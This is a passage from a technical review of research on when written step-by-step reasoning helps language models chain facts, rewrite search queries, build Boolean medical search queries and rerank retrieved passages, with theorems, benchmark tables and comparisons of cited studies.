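The proof starts from the fact that a weighted average of two distributions minimises the sum of their cross-entropies. For neighbouring variables, the learner therefore settles on a mixture of the true conditional probability and 1/k. For variables further apart, the training data contribute nothing to R, so only the uniform term matters and the direct estimate is exactly 1/k. The last part of the proof chains the neighbouring estimates together, one link at a time, and shows that the result is again a mixture:

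step-by-step estimate = λp + (1 − λ)/k,

where p is now the true probability for the distant pair and λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The squared bias of this estimate is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate. Reasoning therefore gets closer to the truth, unless the truth happens to be 1/k, in which case both estimates are already right.

The chained estimate still falls short of the true probability because the learner's estimate of each link is imperfect. In the example above, suppose the learner gives the truth a weight of 0.9 on each link. It then estimates the probability that B copies A as 0.86 instead of 0.9, and the chain gives 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76, an error of 0.06 compared with 0.32 for the direct estimate. Here λ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and every further link would reduce it.

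The proof also needs a symmetry condition. For any two variables, the conditional probabilities must add up to 1 over the values of the earlier variable as well as over those of the later one. The copying example meets this condition, but many real relations don't. Prystawski and colleagues can relax it if the learner falls back on each value's overall frequency instead of 1/k. Their trained transformers did this, although the theorem doesn't explain why.

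In practice, too, a transformer trained on A→B and B→C doesn't learn A→C directly. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports an experiment with 200 triples of items. A multi-layer transformer was trained on all three links for 140 of the triples, but only on A→B and B→C for the other 60. For those 60, its weights from A to C hardly changed and its direct predictions of C from A were no better than a uniform guess, so training on the 140 complete triples hadn't taught it to combine links in general.

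### Experiments on artificial networks

To test for the gap in less tidy conditions, Prystawski and colleagues used Bayesian networks, in which arrows show the direct influences between variables. They generated 100 networks, each with 100 two-valued variables, and favoured strong influences. They then kept the ten networks whose distant pairs were most strongly related and held 25 of those pairs out of training in each. This selection makes sense because there is nothing to gain from reasoning about weakly related pairs, but it means the results show how the gap arises and not how common it is.

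For each network, they trained a small transformer of about 33 million parameters from scratch on a million samples. Each sample listed variables and their values in random order, such as "X17=0, X92=0", and never included both members of a held-out pair. The table below shows how the training data otherwise differed. Its third column gives the mean squared error of direct predictions for strongly related pairs that did appear together in training.

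| Training data | Variables in each sample | Direct error on pairs seen together | Did written steps help on held-out pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One variable and its near neighbours, with a fifth left out at random | 0.003 to 0.004 | Yes |
| Wrong local | Groups based on the arrows of a different network | 0.052 to 0.056 | No |
| Fully observed | Nearly all 100 | 0.013 | Hardly |

The experimenters compared three main ways to estimate a held-out relation between two variables. For the direct estimate, the model gave the target variable's probability immediately. For the scaffolded estimate, the experimenters named the variables that connect the pair, and the model filled in their values one by one. For the free estimate, the model chose which variables to write down until it reached the target. The experimenters averaged the scaffolded and free estimates over ten samples.

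After local training, the scaffolded and free estimates were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the direct estimates. So the model could find useful steps without help. The variables it wrote down blocked every path of influence between the observed variable and the target in 70 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent after training on the wrong groups. When the experimenters made the model write irrelevant variables instead, its estimates were about as accurate as the direct ones, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

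The other two kinds of training show that written steps help with a held-out pair only if the model has learned the links connecting the two variables well. Models trained on the wrong groups seldom saw variables that influenced each other, so they had no reliable links to chain together. The fully observed result is harder to explain, because the held-out pairs were missing from those data too. One possible reason is that in a list of nearly 100 variables, a model rarely has to predict one variable from a single other, so it learns those simple links more slowly. The errors on pairs seen together fit this explanation.

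Local training also needed less data. With free generation, the locally trained model reached its final accuracy after about 200 million tokens. Prystawski and colleagues also trained a model on complete samples with no pairs held out, so it could learn every relation directly. That model needed about 650 million tokens to reach the same accuracy, though it could eventually do better. However, the locally trained model needs more computation to answer well. Its step-by-step estimates were worse than the direct one with only one or two sampled chains, and better only with more than three. This matters most when someone wants a probability from the model.

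In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman (2025) gave people a similar task. The 162 participants in the analysis learned how neighbouring lights in a row of five were related, then predicted lights from others at any distance. Half of them had only five seconds per prediction. Prystawski and Goodman expected the time limit to reduce accuracy to chance for distant lights and to matter little for neighbours. Instead, accuracy fell at every distance, including between neighbours. People seem to have kept reasoning in steps but made more mistakes in each. If a step goes wrong with probability e, the answer after n steps is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2, which is the copying formula above when e is 0.1. People may instead have reasoned carefully but stopped when time ran out, which could also explain the results.

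### Teaching language models new facts

Full-sized language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell which facts appeared together. To avoid this problem, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both direct and step-by-step answers. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

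All four models could recall the separate facts, and they did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they answered directly. The locality account predicts this gap, which appears here in much larger models and in ordinary English. Balesni and colleagues also tested whether direct answers failed because the facts were stored in the wrong layers, since a model must identify Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace. They trained the first fact into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones, but direct answers didn't improve.

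Direct accuracy did rise above chance when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, as the account would predict. It also rose when both facts were in the prompt, along with facts about ten other triples. This second result may partly explain why written steps didn't help on MuSiQue. That dataset supplies relevant passages with its questions, so a model can attend to both facts at once and doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

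Direct answers are harder when a model has never seen the two facts together, but not always impossible. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and relied on what it already knew about who created that language. The model answered about 20 percent of the combined questions directly, although it can't have seen the person and the answer together. Balesni and colleagues can't fully explain why this result differs from the earlier ones.

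In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch so that they could control all of the training data. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and asked the models questions such as when a person's friend was born. After training on ordinary biographies, a model could recall single facts about 97 percent of the time but directly answer only about 1 percent of these questions. Models from 124 million to 774 million parameters all failed this way.

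Karmim and colleagues then added training text that combined two facts about some of the people. In the best case, direct accuracy on new questions rose to 76 percent for those people but stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone else. Some versions of the added text also lowered accuracy on single facts about the other people, which could have caused failures by itself. But with one version, a model with a Llama-style architecture still got 99 percent of those single facts right and answered only 1 percent of the combined questions correctly. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the training created associations for particular people, not a general ability to combine facts. Accuracy on questions that needed three facts stayed near 1 percent for everyone.

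Adding sentences that left out the friend's name improved direct answers, but adding sentences that named the friend helped only if the training also included the first kind. A likely reason is that when the text includes the name, the model can predict the birthday from it and never has to learn the connection from the first person to the birthday. If so, training on written-out reasoning doesn't automatically teach a model to answer without it. However, direct answers did improve in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, where the shared documents also named the person in the middle. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the different results.

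### Real questions and analogies

Real two-step questions are a weaker test, because the subject and answer may have appeared together in the model's training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, 2024) removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. That left 7,232 questions, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. They counted only questions for which the model could recall both facts and could not give the answer without the subject.

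GPT-4o answered 92.8 percent of the questions correctly with written steps and 7.6 percent without, one of the largest differences in the research on written reasoning. The 7.6 percent average depends heavily on the mix of questions. About 96 percent of the questions are linked by a year, and GPT-4o got 5.7 percent of these right without written steps. It got 84.5 percent right on the 166 questions linked by a country, such as naming the national anthem of the country where a university is located.

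The locality account doesn't predict such high accuracy for countries, since the filter removed pairs that had appeared together. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about a country may more often appear together, or already combined, in training data. That would make the second link unusually strong, but they didn't test it. The filter also used public collections of text rather than the models' training data, so it may have missed some pairs. The models tested date from 2024, and Balesni and colleagues' comparison of leading models on real facts suggests that the gap may shrink as models grow, although memorised answers could produce the same trend.

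In *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the account on analogies such as "nose is to smell as tongue is to taste". They trained a small transformer on artificial analogies between items from two groups. When fewer than one in a thousand training examples mixed the groups, the model struggled to complete mixed analogies directly, but it did well when it wrote down the relation between the first two items before applying it to the third.

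The model could also complete mixed analogies without written steps when the relation was visible in the text, such as putting brackets around a word. Rare combinations were therefore a problem only when the model had to recall the relation from training. The evidence from real words was weaker. Five Llama models all did better on analogies within one subject area than on those across areas. Written steps tended to help with analogies across areas, but the effect varied and was reversed in Llama2-70b. The test had only 60 analogies, 30 of each kind, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

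### Familiar steps and smaller choices

Locality can be seen as one case of the broader principle that written steps replace an unfamiliar question with familiar ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, illustrate this with a model that has practised only single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition. It can still find 7 × 26 by working out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. They prove that the error of a chain is at most the sum of two errors. The first is the error on the final question if every earlier step was right, which is small when that question resembles the training data. The second is the extra error from earlier mistakes, which can lead the model to a different final question.

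How fast the second part grows depends on how much the model's answer changes when the question changes slightly, and on how much the next question changes when earlier questions and answers change. In the simplest case, errors stay bounded if the product of these two quantities is below 1, grow linearly if it is 1, and grow exponentially if it is above 1. In the copying example, an error of 0.05 in the probability of B becomes an error of only 0.04 in that of C, so errors shrink along the chain. The theory assumes that the right sequence of questions is available from the start, but finding that sequence is often the hard part.

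Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on gaps in the training data. They argue that the error in choosing among N possible answers grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions the model effectively uses to represent its input. If d is 4, choosing directly among 10,000 answers gives an error of 100 in arbitrary units. Reaching the same answers through four choices among 10 options each gives a total error of about 13. Splitting further into eight choices raises the total to about 14. With only four possible answers, any split increases the error.

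If Nadgir and colleagues are right, written steps can help even when training covered the direct question well, as long as there are many possible answers. The locality account predicts no gain in that case. Both theories could be right, since a hard question might have thousands of possible answers and also join facts from different documents. But a large number of answers can't easily explain the gain on the Bayesian networks, where each variable has only two values.

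### From linking facts to searching for them

The locality account is most useful for predicting which factual questions need written steps. A model shouldn't need them when a question's subject and answer often appear on the same page, but they should help when a question joins two specialised subjects and the model knows the relevant facts about each. This rule is hard to apply because users can't inspect the training data of most models, and the results for countries and years show that co-occurrence isn't the only factor.

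The experiments also don't test search. In the Bayesian networks, the model had learned all the links it needed, and the possible steps came from a fixed list of 100 variables. A model that writes a search query may not know the linking fact and has to choose words that will find it.

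## Writing a search query

Most searches work because the question and the useful page share words. When they don't, the searcher has to work out what a useful page would say and search for that instead, which is the main argument that writing a query needs reasoning.

### The query-document gap

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and to words that appear often in the document, and adjusts for document length. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings. It then ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, so it can match "car" with "automobile".

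*TongSearch-QR* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who wants a substitute for a function, A. The right document describes another function, B, but may never mention A or suggest that B could replace anything. Keyword search then has nothing to match, and a dense retriever has little more to work with. To find the document, someone first has to work out what A does and which other function does the same job.

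Qin and colleagues call this a reasoning gap. "Query-document gap" is a clearer name because it distinguishes this gap, which is between two texts and exists no matter who writes the query, from the statistical reasoning gap, which is in a model's own estimates.

Either gap can occur without the other. If many web pages in the training data list B as an alternative to A, a model can name B at once, even though B's documentation doesn't match the question. The two gaps would be connected if the training data described A's purpose on one page and B's purpose on another, but never mentioned A and B together. The model should then do better if it writes down the purpose before it names a substitute. The theorem on chained estimates supports this only by analogy, since it doesn't cover documents or search engines. The main experiments on query writing can't test the connection, because they use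 models whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

### The BRIGHT benchmark

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) tests searches with a large query-document gap, using 1,384 questions in 12 subjects. Seven of the subjects come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and for these the query is a user's whole post. A passage counts as relevant if it comes from a web page linked in a well-rated answer and three annotators, two of them experts, agree that it helps with the question. The annotators also searched Google for pages on the same topic that don't help and added them to the collection, so matching the topic is not enough to find the relevant passages.

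Two other subjects concern programming. In one, the right documents are pages from the manual of Pony, a rare programming language. In the other, they are solved problems that the exercise site LeetCode lists as similar to the one in the query. The last three subjects are mathematical, and the right document is either a theorem or a solved problem that uses the same theorem or technique as the query.

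The score is nDCG@10. Each relevant document in the top ten results adds 1/log₂(rank + 1) to a total, and the score is that total as a percentage of the highest possible total. If a question has only one relevant document, a search scores 100 for ranking it first, 63 for second, 29 for tenth and 0 for anything lower. On BRIGHT, keyword search scored 14.5 and a dense retriever scored 18.3, though the same retriever scored 59.0 on an older collection of mostly factual searches.

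### What rewriting the question adds

Su and colleagues then asked language models to identify the essential problem in each post, reason step by step about what the relevant documents should contain, and draft an answer. They used each model's full output as the query. This raised scores by up to 12.2 points and helped keyword search more than it helped any dense retriever.

Qin and colleagues used almost the same instructions with newer models. With keyword search, the average score was 14.5 for the original questions, 26.5 for text written by GPT-4o, and 30.2 for text written by the reasoning model o1-preview.

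| Subject | Original question | Text by GPT-4o | Text by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 18.9 | 53.6 | 64.2 |
| Earth science | 27.2 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Economics | 14.9 | 24.3 | 27.6 |
| Psychology | 12.5 | 38.6 | 43.1 |
| Robotics | 13.6 | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 18.4 | 22.7 | 29.1 |
| Sustainable living | 15.0 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| LeetCode | 24.4 | 19.3 | 21.2 |
| Pony manual | 7.9 | 17.7 | 15.9 |
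| Contest mathematics | 6.2 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Solved problems with the same theorem | 10.4 | 18.9 | 24.0 |
| Theorems | 4.9 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Average | 14.5 | 26.5 | 30.2 |

Biology, earth science and psychology account for about 60 percent of GPT-4o's total gain. It gained only about 5 points in robotics and on Stack Overflow.

On LeetCode, GPT-4o's text lowered the score from 24.4 to 19.3, and every other model that Qin and colleagues tested lowered it too. This is probably because the query and the right documents are both programming problems and already share many words, which a long discussion of the solution dilutes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting helped with finding solved problems that use the same theorem, where the query and the documents are also both problems. Su and colleagues had used GPT-4 to rephrase those questions as applied scenarios, so a model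 that names the theorem may be putting back a word that the rephrasing removed.

Some later tests leave these cases out. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) builds a new benchmark from only the StackExchange questions, because the programming and theorem sets depend heavily on specialised syntax or formal logic. This choice is reasonable for a test of general searches, but it makes rewriting look more useful. The average gain from GPT-4o's rewrites is 12.0 points across all 12 subjects and 16.7 across the seven from StackExchange.

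A search engine can also close part of the gap by itself. In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a dense retriever for this kind of question. A language model read a document, wrote a hard question that the document would help answer, and then wrote a decoy document that looked relevant but didn't help. Training moved each question's embedding closer to its document's and further from the decoy's. The retriever scored 24.4 on BRIGHT's original questions, almost as high as keyword search with GPT-4o's text. Another dense retriever, ByteDance's Seed1.5-Embedding, scored 27.2 without any rewriting.

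So some of the inference that connects a question to its document can take place in the retriever's weights instead of in writing. But Shao and colleagues wrote their training questions from BRIGHT's own document collections, so their retriever might do worse on unfamiliar documents. It also scored higher, at 29.9, when GPT-4 rewrote the questions.

### A separate thinking stage

The gains so far come from text that contains reasoning. The evidence conflicts on whether a model should also think before it writes that text.

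Qin and colleagues trained small models to rewrite questions by reinforcement learning. The reward was the increase in similarity to a good answer,

R(q, q′) = average over good answers d of [sim(q′, d) − sim(q, d)],

where q is the question, q′ is the rewritten version and a fixed embedding model measures the similarity. Their model with 7 billion parameters scored 27.9 with keyword search, which is better than GPT-4o.

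They then trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One wrote the query straight away and scored 22.7. The other first wrote out its thinking in a separate block. It scored 21.4 when both the thinking and the final text served as the query, and 20.9 when only the final text did. Qin and colleagues explain that the rewritten query already contains the reasoning, so a separate thinking stage adds little.

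This explanation fits their set-up. Their standard instructions tell the model to think step by step and draft an answer with as many thoughts as it has, and all of that text goes into the query. The experiment therefore compares one round of written reasoning with two, rather than with none. It also used only their smallest model, and the differences of 1 to 2 points could be partly due to chance in training.

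Lei, Shen and Yates (2025), in *ThinkQE*, found that a thinking stage helped. They gave a model the question and the top results of a keyword search, warned it that most of these were wrong, and asked it to write a passage that answers the question. They added the passage to the query and repeated the process for several rounds. On BRIGHT's StackExchange questions, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 32.5 when it thought first and 29.8 when they filled in a dummy thought so that it started on the passage at once.

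The two results are compatible. Lei, Shen and Yates asked for a finished passage, so the model could reason only in the thinking stage. Their model had also learned to use long reasoning before the experiment, whereas Qin and colleagues had to teach a much smaller model to think while also teaching it to write queries. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, also suggests a small benefit from thinking. In Qin and colleagues' test, R1's text scored 29.6 and V3's scored 27.8, even though the query left out R1's thinking. R1 also had other kinds of further training, so thinking may not explain all of that difference.

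### Inference, vocabulary or a guessed answer

Rewriting a query could help for three reasons. The model may infer what the right document is about, it may add synonyms and related terms that happen to match, or it may guess the answer and search for text that resembles the guess. All three apply in the programmer's case, because when the model names function B, it infers what the document is about, guesses the answer and adds a matching term.

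The idea of searching with a guess comes from HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), which Gao, Ma, Lin and Callan introduced in 2022. A language model writes a made-up document that answers the question, and a dense retriever looks for real documents with similar embeddings. The made-up document may contain false details and still resemble the right one more than the question does. For example, almost any attempt to explain why a plant's leaves have turned yellow will mention iron or soil acidity, even if the question doesn't.

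Much of the gain on BRIGHT seems to come from searching with the model's guess at an answer. When Lei, Shen and Yates ran HyDE with the same 14-billion-parameter model, keyword search and no thinking stage, the score on the StackExchange questions rose from 17.0 to 27.2. Thinking added only 2.7 points in their other experiment.

The models can also answer these questions fairly well without any documents. Su and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the StackExchange questions, and it scored 77.7 out of 100 without documents and 81.8 with the correct ones. A model that can nearly answer a question on its own should have no trouble writing a good imitation of the correct document.

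StackExchange posts and answers are public, so GPT-4o may have seen a discussion in training and recalled it and its links instead of working anything out. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) examines this possibility by checking whether the documents that models generate contain information from the correct evidence. In a related check on BRIGHT, Su and colleagues trained a dense retriever further on StackExchange material, and its average score barely changed (20.4 compared with 20.5). This suggests that retrievers don't benefit much from having seen the documents, but the check didn't test whether GPT-4o benefited when it wrote the queries.

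BM25 keyword search ignores word order, so reasoning can help only by changing which words are in the query and how often they appear. Shao and colleagues found that every retriever they tested did better as the rewritten query grew from 64 to 256 tokens. Beyond that, two dense retrievers levelled off, while keyword search kept improving. When they split the question into several smaller questions and searched for each, one retriever's score fell from 20.4 to 17.3 and another's from 12.1 to 10.5. Splitting a question takes some reasoning but probably adds few new words.

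An example from *ThinkQE* shows how hard it is to separate vocabulary from inference. The query is "who is robert gray". Without thinking, the model described the American captain who explored the Columbia River in 1792. With thinking, it wrote about twice as much and added terms such as "explorer" and "Pacific Northwest". Lei, Shen and Yates argue that thinking brings out other interpretations of a query, but here it only added more detail about the same man.

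The best evidence for inference comes from *Integrating Chain-of-Thought into Generative Retrieval* (2026), which describes a model that generates document identifiers directly and writes thoughts between them. Without the thoughts, it found fewer of the right documents, especially on MuSiQue, whose questions link several facts. The model doesn't search a keyword index, so the thoughts can't help by adding words that match one. They seem to help the model get from one document to the next, much as written steps help a model link facts it learned separately.

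A direct test would compare queries of equal length that contain related terms without an answer, a guessed answer without reasoning, or the full reasoning. None of these studies ran this test. For now, the gain on BRIGHT shows that a model's knowledge is useful for searching, but only part of the gain can count as evidence that reasoning helps.

### Guessing first and searching second

Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, tested whether it helps a model to start with a guess. They used Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions from each of three datasets that require linking facts. The model first answers without reasoning. It then writes a few short statements that would connect the question to its guess, and uses each statement as a search query. Finally, it reads the search results and reasons to an answer.

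One question was which conference Justin Bannan's college football team belongs to. The model guessed the Big Ten, based on the incorrect statement that Bannan played for Penn State. Searching for that statement still found a page with the correct team, Colorado. Another result mentioned Colorado's move to the Pac-12, which the dataset counts as the correct answer.

Guessing first gave exactly the right answer to 20.2 percent of questions on average, compared with 17.3 percent for a single search with the original question. The best of the more elaborate methods, most of which reason first and search repeatedly, averaged 17.9 percent. It beat guessing first on one dataset, HotpotQA, by 22.2 to 20.8 percent, but failed to complete about 43 percent of all the questions.

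Sengupta and Wang call the guess System 1 and the rest System 2. But the statements connecting the question to the guess are written reasoning, and they come before the search. The experiment is therefore about the order of guessing and reasoning, and doesn't show that a model can write good queries without reasoning.

It isn't clear that the guess improved the queries, either. In one variant, the model had to give its final answer without seeing its guess or the connecting statements. Accuracy fell to 14.4 percent, below the 17.3 percent for a single plain search, and was lower on all three datasets. Apparently, the guess led to no better documents than a plain search, and the model benefited mainly from having its first answer to check or fall back on. The two methods use different prompts, so this comparison is rough.

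The method also depends on the model producing a specific guess. When asked about an actor's 1940 film that it couldn't identify, the model wrote statements with placeholders instead of names, and the searches then returned the wrong film.

### Training a model to search as it goes

A question that links several facts often takes more than one query, because the model needs the first result to write the second query. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) includes results for IRCoT, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching. With Qwen3-8B and no special training, IRCoT averaged 32.0 percent on seven sets of factual questions, compared with 31.7 percent for a single search. IRCoT raised accuracy from 7.1 to 13.5 percent on MuSiQue but lowered it by 5 to 6 points on all three sets of questions that need only one fact. IRCoT also searches more often, so the gain on MuSiQue may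 not be entirely due to the reasoning.

Training changes the picture. Search-R1 is a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search, what to search for and when to answer. Its usual instructions require the model to reason every time it receives new information. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared this "slow thinking" template with a "fast thinking" one that tells the model to search when it needs to and answer when it has enough information. Everything else in the training stayed the same. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B:

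| Dataset | Slow template | Fast template |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (one fact) | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| TriviaQA (one fact) | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| PopQA (one fact) | 43.4 | 45.8 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 36.1 | 42.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linked facts) | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| Bamboogle (linked facts) | 40.6 | 45.3 |
| Average | 40.3 | 42.2 |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, the fast template also scored higher on average, at 29.7 percent compared with 28.9 percent for the slow template. This is evidence against the idea that a model must reason before each search, but it is weaker than the averages suggest. The slow template did better on two of the four datasets with linked facts, where reasoning should matter most. The scores also measure final answers, so they depend on how well the model reads the results as well as on the quality of its queries.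 The fast template doesn't forbid reasoning, so the model may still have done some.

Xu and colleagues trace much of the difference to unstable training. Under the slow template, the model added more and more thinking blocks, and its performance collapsed. In the ten training steps before the collapse, the number of blocks correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with almost zero in stable training. The model had apparently learned to produce blocks because they happened to accompany rewards. This is a problem with how the training assigned credit, so a better training method might fix this without removing the reasoning.

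### Boolean queries for medical reviews

Systematic reviews allow a more direct test because researchers can score the query itself. The goal of a systematic review is to find every study on a medical question. A specialist writes a long Boolean query, which joins synonyms with OR and separate concepts with AND, and runs it on a database such as PubMed. The most important measure is recall, the share of relevant studies that the query finds.

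*AutoBool* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts on 1,000 review topics. The first asks for the query alone and forbids any explanation. The second lets the model reason freely first. The third has it work through the main concepts, such as the patients, the treatment and the outcome. The fourth has it invent the abstract of a relevant study and take search terms from that, much like HyDE. Wang and colleagues also trained models with each prompt, using reinforcement learning that ran the queries on PubMed and rewarded good results. The table gives average recall in percent.

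| Model | Query only | Free reasoning | Concepts | Invented abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 35.9 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 1.0 | 6.8 | 34.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.4 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.2 | 47.2 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 73.8 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 72.9 |

Without training, structured reasoning helped. GPT-4o gained 8 points from going through the concepts. Qwen3-4B's much larger gain is misleading, because reasoning helped it get the syntax right as well as choose the terms. With the first prompt, it wrote a valid query for only 25.6 percent of topics, even with ten attempts each. Inventing an abstract lowered GPT-4o's recall by more than 10 points, possibly because one imaginary study suggests terms that are too narrow for a search that has to find every relevant study.

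After training, both Qwen models had the highest recall when they wrote the query directly. Queries written after free reasoning did have higher precision, meaning that more of the studies they found were relevant. For Qwen3-4B, precision was 5.0 percent with free reasoning and 3.0 percent without. The two versions might therefore just have struck a different balance. The reward used in training gives a way to check. For recall r and precision p, its main part in this version was

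M · r · (1 + log₁₀₁(1 + 100p)),

where M is a constant. The average recall and precision give about 0.91M for the direct query and 0.76M after free reasoning. This is an approximation, since it uses averages, but the direct query seems to have done better at what the training rewarded.

The trained Qwen3-4B also slightly exceeded the 68.7 percent recall of OpenAI's o3, a far larger reasoning model that had no such training. On 72 topics from an older benchmark, the trained Qwen3-4B's direct queries found 83.9 percent of the relevant studies, compared with 84.6 percent for queries written by experts. The model's queries also returned far fewer documents than the experts' queries.

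Wang and colleagues suggest that training lets a model find its own way of building queries, and that reasoning in a prescribed form can interfere with this. They also point out that a Boolean query already sets out its logic, much as Qin and colleagues say of rewritten questions. However, the Llama model did about equally well with all four prompts, so reasoning doesn't always interfere. The Qwen3-4B models that reasoned also produced valid queries slightly more reliably.

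These results show that a model can learn from search engine feedback to write a good query without written reasoning. They may not extend to the programmer's problem. The title of a systematic review usually names the main concepts, so the model mostly has to supply synonyms and combine them correctly. But the programmer's question doesn't name function B, and no list of synonyms for A will produce it.

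## Choosing among documents

Most search systems choose documents in two stages. A fast retriever fetches perhaps 100 candidates, and a slower model, the reranker, puts them in a better order. The main reason to expect choosing to need less reasoning than searching is that a reranker can read the document, while someone writing a query has to imagine what the useful document contains.

### Judging a match in one pass

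The simplest rerankers are pointwise, which means that they score each passage separately. The model reads the question and one passage, and then gives a score z to each token that could come next. The system uses only the scores for "true" and "false":

R = e^z(true) / (e^z(true) + e^z(false)).

The system sorts the passages by R, which lies between 0 and 1. Each judgment takes a single pass through the network, and the system can score many passages at once.

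A single forward pass could well be enough to choose among documents. Attention can compare every word of a passage with every word of the question, and this comparison rarely takes a long chain of dependent steps. Balesni and colleagues found that models combine two facts without explicit reasoning more often when both facts are in the prompt.

If selection relies on the weights, it relies on a general skill of computing relevance from any two texts, which the model learned from many labelled examples. The weights need not store the fact that a particular passage answers a particular question, and the model may never have seen either text. Stored facts can still matter. For the programmer who wants a substitute for function A, a reranker can't identify the documentation for function B as relevant unless it has stored or can infer what A does. The query-document gap can therefore return at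 this stage.

### The same reranker with and without reasoning

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, tested whether written reasoning improves pointwise rerankers. They used about 386,000 pairs of questions and passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 about whether each passage was relevant. They trained one group of models to write such reasoning before answering "true" or "false", and a second group on the same pairs and labels without the reasoning. In a third condition, they made the models trained to reason answer at once by filling in a dummy thought that said the thinking was finished.

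All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and each reordered the top 100 passages from a keyword search. The table gives their average nDCG@10.

| Test | Parameters | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason | Trained to reason, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 1.5 billion | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| MS MARCO | 3 billion | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| MS MARCO | 7 billion | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
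| BRIGHT | 1.5 billion | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| BRIGHT | 3 billion | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| BRIGHT | 7 billion | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

On average, the direct rerankers scored higher at every size, even on BRIGHT's difficult questions. At 3 billion parameters, though, the result is close to a tie. Each kind of reranker did better in six of BRIGHT's twelve subjects, and the direct one's whole lead comes from the Pony programming manual, where it scored 42.0 against 26.2. At 7 billion parameters, the direct reranker did better in every subject except contest mathematics.

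The starting order on BRIGHT matters too. It came from a keyword search with queries that GPT-4 had rewritten, and it already scored 27.0. The rerankers received only the original questions. Every reranker with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters made the order worse, whether or not it reasoned, and the largest reasoning reranker raised the score by less than a point. GPT-4 had evidently put some of the necessary inference into the rewritten queries, and the smaller rerankers couldn't reproduce it from the original questions.

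Switching reasoning off slightly improved results on MS MARCO at all three model sizes. On BRIGHT, it lowered the smallest model's score by 4 points, made almost no difference to the middle one's and raised the largest one's by 3 points. The largest model's gain is surprising because its training as a reranker had included no direct answers. The smallest model may have needed the written steps because its immediate judgments were poor.

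### Passages that are somewhat relevant

Jedidi and colleagues attribute the harm to how reasoning changes the scores. In one of their examples, the search is for how to help a jammed finger, and the passage compares jammed and broken fingers and mentions in passing that a splint can treat both. The reasoning the model generated described the passage as "somewhat relevant", but the model could output only true or false. It output true and gave the passage a score of 0.999, while the direct reranker gave it 0.374.

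Once a chain of reasoning has ended in "true", the next token is almost certain to be "true". A passage with full instructions and one that barely mentions a splint can then both score close to 1, so their order depends on tiny differences. On one year of MS MARCO questions, the direct 7-billion-parameter reranker gave 11.4 percent of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning reranker gave almost no passages a score in that range, but the share rose to 21.4 percent when its reasoning was switched off.

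With reasoning, this model ranked passages worse but was usually better at deciding whether each one was relevant. When Jedidi and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a yes, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher with reasoning than without on four of five sets of MS MARCO questions.

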